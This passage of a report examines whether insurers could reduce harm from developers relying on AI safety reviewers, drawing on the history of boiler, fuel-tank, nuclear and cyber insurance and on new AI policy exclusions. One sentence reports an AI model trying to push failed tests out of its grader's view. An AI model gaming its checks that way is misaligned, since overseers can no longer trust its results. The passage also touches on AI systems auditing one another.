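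British insurers and inspection societies also fought against public inspection. In July 1869, board members of one boiler insurer traveled to London to lobby members of Parliament while a bill for government inspection was pending. The bill's sponsors withdrew it the next month without a debate, probably because of such pressure. The parliamentary committee that studied boiler explosions in 1870 and 1871 recommended against compulsory inspection, and its chairman also sat on the Manchester association's committee. Parliament passed a boiler explosions law in 1882, but it provided only for inquiries after an explosion. Any estimate of what private inspection achieved should therefore subtract what public inspection would have achieved while insurers helped to block it.

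The American record is more favorable to insurers because state law eventually backed their inspectors, but that backing also makes it harder to credit insurers alone. Fourteen years after Hartford Steam Boiler began work, boilers were still exploding almost every other day. The states' inspection laws came after 1905, when steel had already replaced iron and manufacturers had adopted Hartford's standards. Fitch observed that boiler accidents were more common in the United States than in England, where insurers had started earlier, but he attributed this to American haste and rapid industrial growth.

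Railroad locomotives help show what public law could do without insurers. Most of their boilers were uninsured, and explosions were frequent and expensive. The Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator, then took control of boiler design and inspection, and Fitch noticed fewer explosions within a few years. *Running Out of Steam* (Aldrich 2007), a later detailed study of the program, concluded that federal inspectors sharply reduced defects in locomotives through the 1920s. The gains were costly, and they stalled after 1932. Still, inspection seems to have worked when the inspector represented the government and had no money at stake.

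Some of the improvement would probably have happened under any system. Aldrich points out in *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970* that even dangerous trades are now far safer than they were in 1900. Few of those trades had regular visits from anyone like a boiler insurer's engineer.

The evidence for fire insurance has a similar weakness. Trout and colleagues give the example of a circuit breaker that detects dangerous electrical arcs. UL studied the technology in 1995 and issued a standard in 1996, and the electrical code required the device from 1999. Federal engineers estimated that it could prevent half or more of electrical fires. Home fires involving electrical failure fell by 27%, from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019. That is an improvement, but older houses often lack the device, and wiring and appliances changed in other ways over those 23 years.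 The insurance industry also no longer controlled UL by then, so the example is better evidence for good standards than for insurers.

Trout and colleagues also argue that premium discounts for well-graded towns exist "because the schedules work", and cite an estimate that adopting updated building codes saves $11 for every $1 it costs. The estimate measures the savings from updated codes, but not how many towns adopted better codes because insurers were grading them.

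Insurers paid for testing before governments would, trained inspectors, and wrote rules that legislators could later adopt. But they could not alone reach owners who didn't want insurance.

### What made inspection work

An inspector could find many of the faults that made a boiler dangerous, such as a corroded plate or an overloaded valve, and two competent inspectors would usually agree about them. The Grover explosion was an exception if its cause really was undetectable. A developer's AI reviewer is much harder to inspect, because its tendency to give false clearances isn't visible in any one part of it.

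Engineers also understood roughly why boilers failed. Witnesses before Parliament in 1870 agreed that the main causes were bad construction and misuse. Insurers could therefore set a safe pressure, charge more for a higher one and tell the owner what to repair. Boilers also changed slowly, so an inspection remained informative for months. AI products change much faster, and Trout and colleagues accept that this makes the comparison with electrical appliances imperfect. An annual inspection of the hypothetical developer with 40 updates a year would be out of date in little more than a week.

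Boiler explosions were frequent enough for insurers to learn from, and most were small enough for an insurer to survive. Until shortly before 1916, the usual cover was about $5,000 per boiler. Insurers learned that sawmills had many explosions because of poor care, while street railways and power companies had fewer but cost insurers more than average. Engineers also shared what they knew. In *On Steam Boiler Explosions and their Records*, Marten left out the names of the firms involved because he considered them unnecessary.

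Even these insurers could not predict large disasters. Fitch compared predicting them from past disasters to predicting earthquakes. In 1894, 36 boilers exploded together at Shamokin, Pennsylvania, but they stood close to one another, and the explosion did not affect boilers in Ohio. Distance would not protect developers that share an AI reviewer in the same way.

Enforcement also depended on customers needing the insurer's policy or inspection. British boiler owners could operate without either, and more than four-fifths did. American owners in states with inspection laws had to have their boilers inspected, and mortgage lenders required fire insurance.

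Finally, the inspectors did not work for the owner, and their employer lost money if they missed something. A system in which one Claude model audits another is more like a mill that relies on its own engineer, however capable he is. Independence alone was not enough, though. Some British owners bought a policy that covered only a token sum, perhaps £100, to get a cheap inspection, and the insurer, with so little to lose, sometimes sent no one. The *Bradford Observer* suggested in 1879 that an insurer that neglected an inspection should pay for all the damage if the boiler exploded. Logue found that insurers in most US states now risk a lawsuit only if they inspect, which gives them nearly the opposite incentive.

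## When has insurance reduced harm, and when has it failed to?

Since the age of steam, insurers have begun to cover fuel tanks, nuclear plants, police departments, company boards and computer networks. They have probably made their customers safer in some of these fields, but in others they have mostly paid for the damage or helped customers avoid blame for it.

### The dispute over regulation by insurance

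Ben-Shahar and Logue's case for insurers, in the condensed article that the Cato Institute published, starts with the information a regulator needs. To regulate someone's conduct, a regulator has to find out what that person does and set a sensible standard. They argue that government officials have no general advantage in getting this information and that their pay doesn't depend on how well they use it, whereas an insurer that misjudges a customer loses money.

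Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, two scholars of insurance law, responded to this idea in a 2022 article on its limits. Both sides agree that insurers sometimes reduce harm, but they disagree about how often and by how much. One of Abraham and Schwarcz's objections, as Trout describes it, is that competition discourages insurers from spending on safety. If an insurer pays an engineer to make a factory safer, a rival that spent nothing can offer the factory a lower premium and take the customer. They also don't credit insurance with the care that a deductible encourages, because they regard the deductible as a part of the risk that the customer never insured. Trout finds this misleading, because even a small deductible can change behavior a great deal.

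Avraham and Porat (2023), in *The Dark Side of Insurance*, are more suspicious of insurers' motives. When an insurer pays a ransom to hackers, the hackers can afford more attacks, which lead more companies to buy cyber insurance. Avraham and Porat worry that insurers might even take steps to increase such risks. A motive to increase risk isn't evidence that insurers do so, and Trout replies that most of their efforts already go toward reducing it.

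### When prevention outweighs moral hazard

In his article, Trout tries to work out when each side is right. His employer sells AI insurance but didn't fund the article. In his model, being insured makes customers less careful while the insurer's efforts make them more careful, so harm falls only if the second effect is larger.

Trout draws this as a diagram, but a little algebra gives the exact condition. Let $H$ be the expected harm without insurance, $m$ the proportion by which moral hazard raises it, and $p$ the share of the resulting harm that the insurer prevents. Expected harm with insurance is then

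$$H(1+m)(1-p),$$

which is less than $H$ only if

$$p > \frac{m}{1+m}.$$

The hypothetical developer's human panel misses 10% of defects, for an expected loss of $2 million a year. If the developer gives the panel less time after buying full cover, and the panel then misses 12.5%, the expected loss rises to $2.5 million, so $m$ is 25%. The insurer has to prevent more than a fifth of that loss before anyone outside the company is better off.

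An insurer can fail this test and still make money. If it charges the developer $3 million a year and prevents no harm, the premium still covers the expected claims, but the public faces more danger than before. An insurer's profits are therefore poor evidence that it reduces harm.

The model also implies that insurers can't improve the precautions of a customer who already takes the right amount of care, so Trout first looks for reasons customers take too little. They may be unable to pay the damages they would owe, in a race with competitors, hoping for a government bailout, or overconfident. He expects insurers to have the most to correct when accidents are rare and very large and hurt strangers. A company whose accidents hurt its own customers loses sales, so it has a reason to be careful even without insurance. For example, a developer loses business if its AI agent deletes a user's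 files, but may not if the agent breaks into a stranger's network.

Whether insurers then do anything useful depends, in Trout's account, on four factors:

| Factor | Insurers tend to prevent more harm when | Insurers tend to prevent less harm when |
|---|---|---|
| Policyholder | It is a large company that can supply good information | It is a consumer or a small business |
| Risk | Losses are very large and the insurer knows that it covers them | The risk changes quickly, claims arrive decades later, or lawyers can cut liability without cutting harm |
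| Insurer | It is a mutual, or specializes in one industry | It is a generalist or a captive |
| Market | One or a few insurers keep the benefits of their own safety work | Many insurers undercut one another to win customers |

Money explains much of the first two rows, since inspecting one customer with a $100 million policy costs far less than inspecting a thousand customers with $100,000 policies. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get disproportionate attention. Insurance can also fail to reduce harm when claims come long after the exposure. Workers breathed in asbestos fibers in the 1950s and 1960s and sued decades later, when an insurer could no longer reward or punish the company's precautions through its premium.

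The last row has an exception. Courts often judge negligence by comparing a company with the rest of its industry. An insurer that covers the whole industry can then keep claims down by keeping the industry's standards low, so a monopoly insurer might do less safety research instead of more.

Trout doesn't quantify any of these factors, and he chose them partly by looking at cases whose outcomes he already knew, so they are best treated as hypotheses.

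### Leaking fuel tanks

The best evidence that insurers' prices can prevent accidents comes from gas stations. In *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011) studied leaks from underground fuel tanks over 14 years. Leaked fuel can contaminate drinking water. Before 1990, nearly all these tanks had a single wall of bare steel, which corrodes. An owner can prevent most leaks by installing a tank made of fiberglass or another material that doesn't corrode.

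Federal rules issued in 1988 required owners of fuel tanks to have at least $1 million of cover for each leak, from an insurer or a state program. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds to help their gas stations comply. The funds did not base their prices on risk, so an owner with rusting tanks paid no more than one with new tanks. By the mid-1990s the Michigan and Illinois funds were insolvent. Illinois raised its gasoline tax to rescue its fund. Michigan closed its fund, and owners there had to buy cover from private insurers, which gave discounts for better equipment.

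The share of Michigan's tanks that leaked then fell by more than 20% relative to nearby states that kept their funds. Yin and colleagues estimate that the change prevented more than 3,000 leaks over eight years and saved roughly $400 million in cleanup costs. Owners had closed or replaced the tanks most likely to leak. The savings estimate leaves out what they paid for replacement tanks.

Researchers studying insurance often can't tell moral hazard from adverse selection. For example, banks that joined a state deposit insurance scheme in Kansas failed more often than banks that stayed out, but perhaps the scheme attracted reckless banks. The comparison of Michigan's gas stations avoids this problem because owners didn't choose between the two kinds of cover. They all preferred the subsidized fund while it lasted, and none could use it afterward. Federal deadlines for better tanks can't explain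 the difference, because they applied in the other states too. Privately insured owners might have had more reason to hide a leak, but the federal penalty for hiding one was $11,000 a day.

The study compares private insurance priced by risk with public insurance at a flat price. It doesn't show that Michigan's stations leaked less than they would have with no insurance, which is the comparison that matters in Trout's model. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) comes closer to that question. They find that fines after an accident don't work well on small firms, which can escape them by declaring bankruptcy, and that firms ignore rules requiring precautions. Insurance can work where these fail because the owner of a dangerous tank pays a higher premium before it leaks.

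An insurer could price the risk of a leak because a tank's material and equipment are easy to check and are good predictors of one. The owner also knew what to buy to lower the premium. An underwriter assessing a developer's AI reviewer would need to find features that are as easy to check and as good at predicting its failures.

### Engineers at nuclear plants

American Nuclear Insurers is a pool of insurance companies formed after the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. It insures US nuclear plants against liability for accidents and is the only seller of some of the coverage they must carry. It insures only the nuclear industry and has nuclear engineers on its permanent staff. They inspect each plant regularly and give it an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to its premium.

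These ratings appear to reflect real differences in safety. Trout reports that they correlate with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's reports on the same plants, and with a usually private safety index from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Insurers also seem to have judged the overall danger better than the government did. A 1981 study used nuclear premiums to estimate that insurers were assuming about one serious accident in every 400 years of reactor operation. A government-commissioned report from 1975 had estimated one in every 20,000 years, a rate 50 times lower. A 1992 review of actual events found the insurers' figure more accurate.

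The insurers may have been partly lucky. They tend to charge extra for any risk they don't understand, and a premium with a large margin for uncertainty implies a high accident rate even if the insurer knows little about reactors.

In a later essay, Trout writes that critical safety incidents at US plants have fallen by more than a factor of ten, "in no small part thanks to insurers". The insurers' contribution is harder to establish, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission supervises the same plants and the industry's own institute rates them. If the insurer's ratings agree with theirs, that shows its inspectors are competent, but a plant might have made the same repairs without them. The insurers also bear only a limited part of the risk. Adjusted for inflation, the most they will cover has hardly grown since 1957.

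Nuclear insurers knew what they were covering, but other insurers have covered risks they had given little thought. Before September 11, 2001, US commercial policies typically included terrorism at no extra charge, so insurers had little reason to think about how their customers might prevent it. Life insurers had included pandemics in their models and came through COVID-19 fairly well. Business interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns, and some learned in court that policies they thought excluded pandemics did not. An insurer that has never thought about AI reviewers won't ask a customer about one, even if its policy covers the resulting harm.

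### Pooled claims, police and monitored drivers

Insurers can also reduce harm by sharing what they learn from claims. The Closed Claims Project collected anesthesia malpractice claims that insurers had closed. Trout and colleagues credit it with safety practices that helped sharply reduce deaths and made insurance easier to get. Better monitoring equipment reached operating rooms in the same period, so the drop in deaths can't be credited entirely to the project.

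Pooling claims helps most with rare mistakes. If an error kills one patient every ten years at a typical hospital, the staff may blame bad luck. The combined claims of 100 such hospitals would include about ten such deaths a year, enough to show a pattern. Serious false clearances would be similarly rare at any one developer. The hypothetical developer, with one defective release every twelve and a half years, would learn little from its own failures.

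Cities and towns buy insurance against lawsuits over their police officers' conduct. Trout lists this among the successes and cites John Rappaport's 2016 article *How Private Insurers Regulate Public Police*, but gives no count of injuries avoided. An insurer can't supervise an arrest, but it can ask about training, written rules on the use of force and records of complaints. It could similarly examine how a developer uses an AI reviewer without repeating each assessment. Trout notes that nearly all the best-known successes, including police insurance, involve mutuals. One reason is that a mutual's members often know more about the work than an outside insurer would.

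Car insurance provides an unusually clear example of monitoring reducing risk. Drivers in one US program could let their insurer observe their driving in exchange for a possible discount. Safer drivers were more likely to sign up, but selection was not the only effect. According to a study by Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman that Trout cites, the drivers who signed up then became about 30% safer still. An insurer that continuously received a developer's review records might have a similar effect, if the records showed mistakes as clearly as hard braking shows bad driving.

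### Insurers that left the risk alone

A 2004 study by Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found strong evidence that moral hazard from car insurance increases traffic deaths. Pollution insurance seems to have reduced rare disasters such as oil spills, but it has sometimes made insured firms worse at preventing small, frequent releases.

Insurers of directors and officers have done little to prevent the misconduct they insure against. In a 2006 article, Tom Baker and Sean Griffith called these insurers "the missing monitor". According to Trout's summary, the article found that they often fail to take steps that could meaningfully limit corporate wrongdoing. Baker and Swedloff similarly describe a customer that sent its insurer's safety advice straight back.

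Relying on an AI safety assessment is a management decision. Executives decide whether to keep the human panel, how much to spend on checking the AI, and whether to delay a product when the panel and the AI disagree. Directors' and officers' insurers have mostly stayed out of such choices. A product liability insurer can intervene somewhat more easily, since it can ask about tests and defects without criticizing the board.

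Insurers can also focus on preventing lawsuits rather than harm. Shauhin Talesh studied insurance against employees' discrimination claims and found that insurers mostly coached employers on how to avoid lawsuits and gave much less attention to making workplaces fairer. An insurer might similarly advise a developer to have an employee sign every AI-generated safety assessment. The signature might impress a jury, but the employee would catch defects only if they had time to look for them.

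### Cyber insurance

In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand the market for cyber insurance. Officials hoped insurers would find out which security measures worked and give discounts for them. Insurers seemed better placed than the government to do this because they had data on past claims and could update their requirements every year.

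The cyber insurance market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, argue that it did little to improve security. Schwarcz also co-wrote the 2022 critique of regulation by insurance. Most cyber insurers, he and Wolff write, set premiums by a company's revenue and industry. Insurers also ask applicants long lists of security questions, but the answers can mislead. A company may truthfully say that it uses multi-factor authentication but have forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Thorough technical inspections would find such gaps, but they are expensive, and an insurer that insists on them may lose customers to one that doesn't. CSIS similarly observes that the market took about 20 years to mature and never built the means to verify what customers claimed.

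Insurers also had trouble learning which precautions to demand. Companies had no legal duty to report most attacks, and attackers kept changing their methods. Insurers caused some of the lack of information themselves. Schwarcz and Wolff explain in a second essay, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), that insurers supply lawyers to oversee the investigation of an attack. The lawyers sometimes don't want anyone to record which safeguards were in place, because people suing the company could use the record as evidence. The insurer may then pay the claim without learning what would have prevented the attack.

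This makes financial sense for an insurer. A 2015 study by the Ponemon Institute put a breached company's average legal costs at $1.07 million, more than the $990,000 it spent on detecting and investigating the breach. But Trout concedes that lawyers have sometimes prevented outside investigators from sharing their findings even with the company that was attacked.

The same practice could do more damage after a false clearance. To prevent another one, the developer would need records of what evidence the AI reviewer had, how it reasoned and whether a person had noticed warning signs. An injured person's lawyer would most want to see those same records. Other developers may use the same model as a reviewer, and they would learn nothing from the investigation if its findings stayed secret.

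Both sides favor laws that require disclosure. Trout also wants liability that doesn't depend on proving negligence, so that lawyers have less to gain by hiding a mistake. He points to workers' compensation. Once US law made employers clearly responsible for injuries at work in the 1910s, insurers put more effort into inspection and safety engineering, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Machinery and working practices improved in many ways over those decades, so the figure doesn't show how much insurers or the law contributed.

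### Do low loss ratios show better security?

Trout's main reply to Schwarcz and Wolff is that cyber insurers have priced the risk well. He takes 40% to 60% as a typical target loss ratio. In 2017 the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks caused insured losses of about $60 million and $3 billion, yet US cyber insurers' loss ratio that year was only 32.4%. Even the worst-hit sellers of large policies rarely had loss ratios above about 130%, and most recovered within a year or two.

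By Trout's own standard, a ratio below 40% suggests that insurers charged too much. It is also weak evidence about NotPetya, because some of the largest claims weren't made on cyber policies. The drug company Merck, for instance, claimed $1.4 billion under its property insurance, which wouldn't count toward the cyber figure.

Loss ratios rose sharply in 2020 and 2021. Trout blames the pandemic, which sent employees home to work on poorly protected computers, and notes that the ratios later fell. The pandemic probably explains part of the rise. But Schwarcz and Wolff date the unexpected surge in ransomware claims to 2019 and 2020, and if it began in 2019, the pandemic can't have started it.

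The recovery is equally ambiguous, because insurers doubled or tripled many premiums. If an insurer charges 1,000 customers $10,000 each and pays $9 million in claims, its loss ratio is 90%. If it then doubles the premium and every customer stays, the ratio falls to 45%, well within Trout's target, even though there are just as many attacks. It could also improve its ratio by excluding the worst attacks or refusing its weakest customers, who would then suffer the same attacks uninsured. Trout acknowledges that exclusions and low limits for catastrophes are part of why cyber insurance is profitable.

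Insurers' current requirements support his view better than loss ratios do. Insurers now demand multi-factor authentication and software that detects intruders on individual computers. Some scan customers' systems continuously, with help from cloud providers, instead of using an annual questionnaire. A company that installs a control to get insurance may well become safer, but how much safer is unclear, since neither the loss ratios nor Schwarcz and Wolff's description of insurers' methods compares attacks on insured companies with attacks on similar uninsured ones. It is therefore less certain that cyber insurance has failed than Schwarcz and Wolff make it sound, although they are right that the improvement officials hoped for in 2012 hasn't been demonstrated.

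Trout also argues that even crude pricing helps. If a premium depends only on a company's size and industry, a company that expands will still pay more, which should discourage reckless growth across the industry.

That wouldn't help with reliance on an AI reviewer. Suppose the hypothetical developer replaces its panel with an AI that misses 30% of defects. Expected losses triple, from $2 million to $6 million a year, but the premium stays the same because the developer's revenue and industry haven't changed. The developer also saves the panel's wages. The insurer might not learn of the problem from claims for some time, because a defective update gets through only about once every four years.

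### Which cases are most like reliance on an AI assessment?

An insurer's chances depend heavily on what it can check and how long the result stays valid:

| Risk | What an insurer can check | How quickly the risk changes | Can one fault affect many customers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel tanks | Material, corrosion protection and leak sensors | Over years | Rarely |
| Nuclear plants | Equipment and operations, through its own engineers | Over years | Rarely |
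| Directors' decisions | Mostly what executives choose to share | With each decision | Rarely |
| Cyber attacks | Answers to questions, and some controls by scanning | Within months | Yes |
| Reliance on an AI reviewer | Records of its verdicts, and its results on test cases | With each new model or update | Yes |

Cyber insurance is the closest match to insuring reliance on AI safety assessments. In both, the technology changes quickly, customers depend on a few suppliers, and a written answer about a safeguard may not show how badly it works. For example, an applicant could truthfully state that people re-examine 10% of its AI's verdicts without mentioning that they spend two minutes on each.

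Schwarcz and Wolff point out that many AI failures are accidents, which should make them easier to predict than cyber incidents, which someone almost always causes on purpose. They doubt that this will help much because AI systems change so fast. Some AI failures also aren't accidents, as when Opus 4.8 tried to push failed tests out of its grader's view.

A more useful difference is that an insurer can test an AI reviewer directly. Trout points out that nobody can cheaply provoke accidents at a working nuclear plant to see how it responds, but people can attack an AI system as often as they like. An insurer could give a developer's reviewer 200 updates with known defects and count how many it approves. Cyber insurers can scan for known weaknesses, but they have no comparable way to count the attacks a company's defenses would miss. An underwriter could use the test result much as it would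 use the condition of a fuel tank, at least until the developer changed the reviewer or the product.

The largest AI developers are like nuclear operators in that there are few of them, each could need a very large policy, and a specialist insurer could afford engineers to study each one. American Nuclear Insurers has these advantages partly because the law requires plants to buy cover and no other insurer competes for some of that business. Without similar rules, a developer that disliked its insurer's questions could switch to another insurer. Most companies that rely on an AI reviewer will be smaller, and an insurer would probably treat them like ordinary cyber customers, with a questionnaire and a few required controls.

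Anesthesia is the best model for learning from failures, but it worked because insurers had detailed claim files and let researchers read them. An AI reviewer can leave a much fuller record than a surgical team does. If lawyers keep that record out of the claim file, as they have after some cyber attacks, insurers will have little information to pool.

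## Would existing policies pay for harm that followed an AI's safety clearance?

An insurer has reason to care how a developer reviews its updates only if the insurer would have to pay when the review fails. Many business policies still don't mention AI, so it is often unclear whether they would cover the harm. Some insurers are now excluding AI losses, occasionally in terms broad enough to rule out cover for harm from a product that an AI only checked.

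### Silent cover

Silent AI cover is cover for AI losses under a policy that neither explicitly includes nor excludes them. It exists because insurers usually cover broad kinds of harm, whatever the cause. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* explains that general liability policies cover "occurrences" (roughly, accidents), while directors' and officers' policies cover "wrongful acts". If a warehouse robot injures a visitor, a general liability policy without an AI exclusion should pay whether the cause was a worn brake or an AI's bad steering.

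Computer attacks once put insurers in the same position. Merck's claim for NotPetya losses under its property insurance is an example of what the industry calls silent cyber. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lloyd's of London then told insurers in its market to state whether they covered cyber losses, and that by 2020 the requirement applied to all their property reinsurance treaties. Insurers added cyber exclusions to ordinary policies and sold separate cyber policies.

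AI may be harder to separate out. It can cause a loss, be the tool someone used to cause it, be the product that failed, or be part of the background. Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* that Nick Studer, who heads the insurance brokerage at Marsh, expects it will often be "impossible to unbundle" AI from the chain of causes.

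The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risks that insurance covers are silent, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, an October 2026 Wall Street Journal article carried by the Hindustan Times. Insurers know little about these risks. A 2025 Lloyd's Market Association survey of 144 people in its market found that underwriters collected little data on how customers use AI, according to CSIS. Some people in the industry think warnings about silent AI are overblown and part of a campaign to sell new policies, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*.

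Existing policies pay for some AI losses. Business Insurance's *AI-related claims emerge, policy wordings yet to change* (2026) reports that one in five insurance professionals surveyed by the broker Gallagher said a client had suffered an AI-related loss in the past year, and that insurance fully covered just over half of those clients.

### The standard exclusions

Insurers asked Verisk, the parent of the Insurance Services Office, for a way to remove generative AI from general liability policies. The office issued three endorsements for use from January 2026. A standard general liability policy has a Coverage A, for bodily injury and property damage, and a Coverage B, for "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation and some invasions of privacy. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes what each endorsement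 removes if the harm arises out of generative AI:

| Endorsement | Where an insurer attaches it | Harm it removes from cover |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability, Coverages A and B | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability, Coverage B only | Personal and advertising injury |
| CG 35 08 | Separate cover for products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

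All three are optional. An insurer worried mainly about chatbots that defame people could attach CG 40 48 and continue to cover injuries.

They also define generative AI the same way, as a machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data and has "the ability to create content or responses", such as text, images or code. A reviewer built on a language model clearly fits this definition because it writes a verdict. A classifier that only gives each update a risk score may not fit, since it's unclear whether a number counts as a response.

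### Insurers' own exclusions

W. R. Berkley, a US insurer, wrote a much broader exclusion, which it calls "absolute", for directors' and officers', professional and fiduciary policies. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* quotes it as removing claims over "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage* reproduces the exclusion's definition of AI, which includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions, and so would cover the classifier that might fall outside Verisk's definition.

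The word "alleged" could let the insurer refuse to defend a case even if the plaintiff is wrong that an AI was involved. CSIS also points out that a plaintiff would have to assert very little.

In April 2026, Jonathan Hopkins, a lawyer at DAC Beachcroft, showed the Lloyd's Market Association an absolute exclusion with the same core wording. His slides, *AI and Policy Wordings* (Hopkins, 2026), list what the exclusion applies to, including a company's "inadequate or deficient policies, practices, procedures, or training" relating to AI, and any product or service the company uses that incorporates AI. Together, these two items would rule out coverage for most lawsuits that accuse a developer of trusting its AI reviewer too much.

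Other insurers set different limits. Hamilton Select excludes professional liability claims "in any way involving" the customer's use of generative AI. Philadelphia Insurance drafted a narrower exclusion for its technology and cyber policy. It removes coverage for content that the customer creates for someone else with generative AI while performing services.

### Filing an exclusion and using it

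In most US states, an insurer must file a new policy form with the state regulator before using it. AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley were among the first large insurers to file AI exclusions, according to Financial Times reporting cited in The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers also asked permission to exclude AI from general liability coverage, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*.

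CSIS reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. It also cites an April report in The Information that state regulators had approved over 80% of large insurers' requests.

Filing an exclusion only gives an insurer the option to use it. AIG told Illinois regulators that generative AI claims would probably increase, but that it had no current plans to use its exclusion. An AIG spokesman told the Wall Street Journal that the company adopts the office's standard forms automatically, so its filing may show little about its intentions. Insurers can also use exclusions without filing them. Surplus lines insurers, which take unusual risks that standard insurers decline, generally don't have to file their forms, and some had AI exclusions before Verisk's took effect.

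There is little evidence of insurers using the AI exclusions. Fewer insurers adopted the endorsements immediately than the 95% that George Lewin-Smith of Testudo, which sells AI cover, had predicted before they took effect. In April 2026 a Gallagher broker said that "a few carriers" were starting to adopt them (Business Insurance, *Insurers, brokers adjust as AI exclusions emerge*, 2026). In July a lawyer who defends insurance disputes saw filings increasing but expected that nobody would know how widely insurers used the exclusions until more policies came up for renewal (Jergler, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). In September Rosanes still described most insurers as silent on AI (*Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, 2026).

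Professional liability insurance seems to have changed faster. The broker Willis found that between January 2025 and January 2026, insurers in that market moved from policies that did not mention AI toward either express AI cover or absolute exclusions, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*.

The most recent reports come from people with something to sell. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells underwriters evidence about AI risk, says in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026), published on November 6, that insurers are removing AI from policies faster than they are adding it. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026), published a week later, reports that exclusions are spreading through general liability and professional policies. That article lists Testudo among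 its topics. Both reports may be right about the trend, but neither gives the number of policies with an exclusion.

Annual renewals also slow the spread of exclusions. A company that renewed its general liability policy in December 2025 might not see an exclusion until December 2026. Verisk is considering further optional exclusions, including one for AI agents.

### One false clearance under four policies

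Suppose the hypothetical developer replaces its human panel with the AI reviewer. The reviewer clears a defective update to the company's AI agent, and $25 million of harm follows. Which policy might pay depends on the kind of harm and on who sues. *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, by the law firm Fenwick, warns that each policy may cover only part of such a loss, while exclusions in several policies overlap.

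**General liability** would be the natural policy to claim on if the agent overheated a customer's furnace and burned the customer's workers, because that is bodily injury and property damage. It wouldn't ordinarily pay if the agent sent a customer's money to the wrong people, because that loss is purely financial. Even for the burns, the insurer might argue that the harm was no accident because the developer deployed the AI deliberately, or that it arose from professional services. Another article in the National Law Review lists both arguments among the defenses insurers may try. The first argument looks weak if the developer honestly believed the update was safe, since most product accidents involve products that somebody deliberately sold.

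If the policy contained CG 40 47, the insurer would have an easier argument. The product is an AI agent that writes text and code, so the injury arguably arose out of generative AI, and the developer would lose cover even if it had kept its human panel to review the update.

Relying on an AI reviewer might be enough by itself to forfeit cover. For example, a manufacturer of heating controllers whose software contains no AI might use an AI reviewer to decide whether each new version is safe. If the reviewer cleared a version that caused a fire, the insurer would argue that the fire arose out of generative AI, because the version would not have shipped without the clearance. In insurance contracts, "arising out of" often requires only a fairly loose connection, and the AI need not be the sole cause.

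The manufacturer would reply that its own faulty code caused the fire and that the reviewer only failed to prevent it. It could add that courts read exclusions narrowly and interpret ambiguous wording against the insurer. It might also claim that human reviewers would have missed the defect too. If humans miss 10% of defects and the AI misses 30%, humans would have missed at most a third of the defects the AI missed.

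Haven Safety AI's *New 2026 Insurance Exclusions and First-of-Its-Kind Federal Ruling Raise the Stakes* (2026) comes closest to this example. The company sells safety software, and its press release summarizes a paper it wrote with the law firm Reed Smith. The release warns that after a workplace accident, general liability insurers may no longer cover a claim tied to an AI's recommendation, such as one about a repair that the insured company made or failed to make. This warning supports the insurer's reading, but it comes from interested parties and is not a ruling.

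The result for the heating manufacturer would probably differ between exclusions:

| Exclusion | Would it apply if an AI only cleared an ordinary product? |
|---|---|
| Verisk's CG 40 47 | Arguable, because the product itself contains no generative AI |
| Berkley's absolute exclusion | Probably, because reviewing a product is a use of AI |
| Hamilton Select's exclusion | Probably, if the reviewer is generative |
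| Philadelphia's exclusion | Probably not, because the verdict is for the company's own use |

No court appears to have decided any of these questions. Haynes Boone's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* observes that an exclusion with words like "in any way involving" could apply when generative AI appears almost anywhere in the chain of events. Bloomberg Government's *Policyholders Should Negotiate to Limit AI Exclusions at Renewal* argues that courts won't enforce an exclusion that removes all the cover a policy provides. That argument would help the agent developer more than the heating manufacturer, because nearly everything the developer sells is AI and an absolute exclusion could leave it with almost no cover.

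**Technology errors and omissions insurance** pays when a technology company's mistakes cost its customers money, so it is the policy most likely to apply if the agent misdirects payments. The developer's use of an AI reviewer may complicate the claim. An example in the National Law Review involves an AI that writes a false note about a patient. If a doctor reads the note and misses the error, the case is ordinary malpractice, but if the note automatically triggers a prescription, it is less clear that the insured person performed a professional service. A developer that releases whatever its AI clears could face the same objection, though releasing software is more plainly the company's own act than an automatic prescription is the doctor's.

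Insurers are also adding AI exclusions to these policies, and a new exclusion can remove cover for past mistakes. Errors and omissions policies usually cover claims made during the policy year, even if the mistake happened earlier. If the developer releases a defective update in March, renews with an absolute AI exclusion in June and is sued in September, the June policy applies and the exclusion could defeat the claim.

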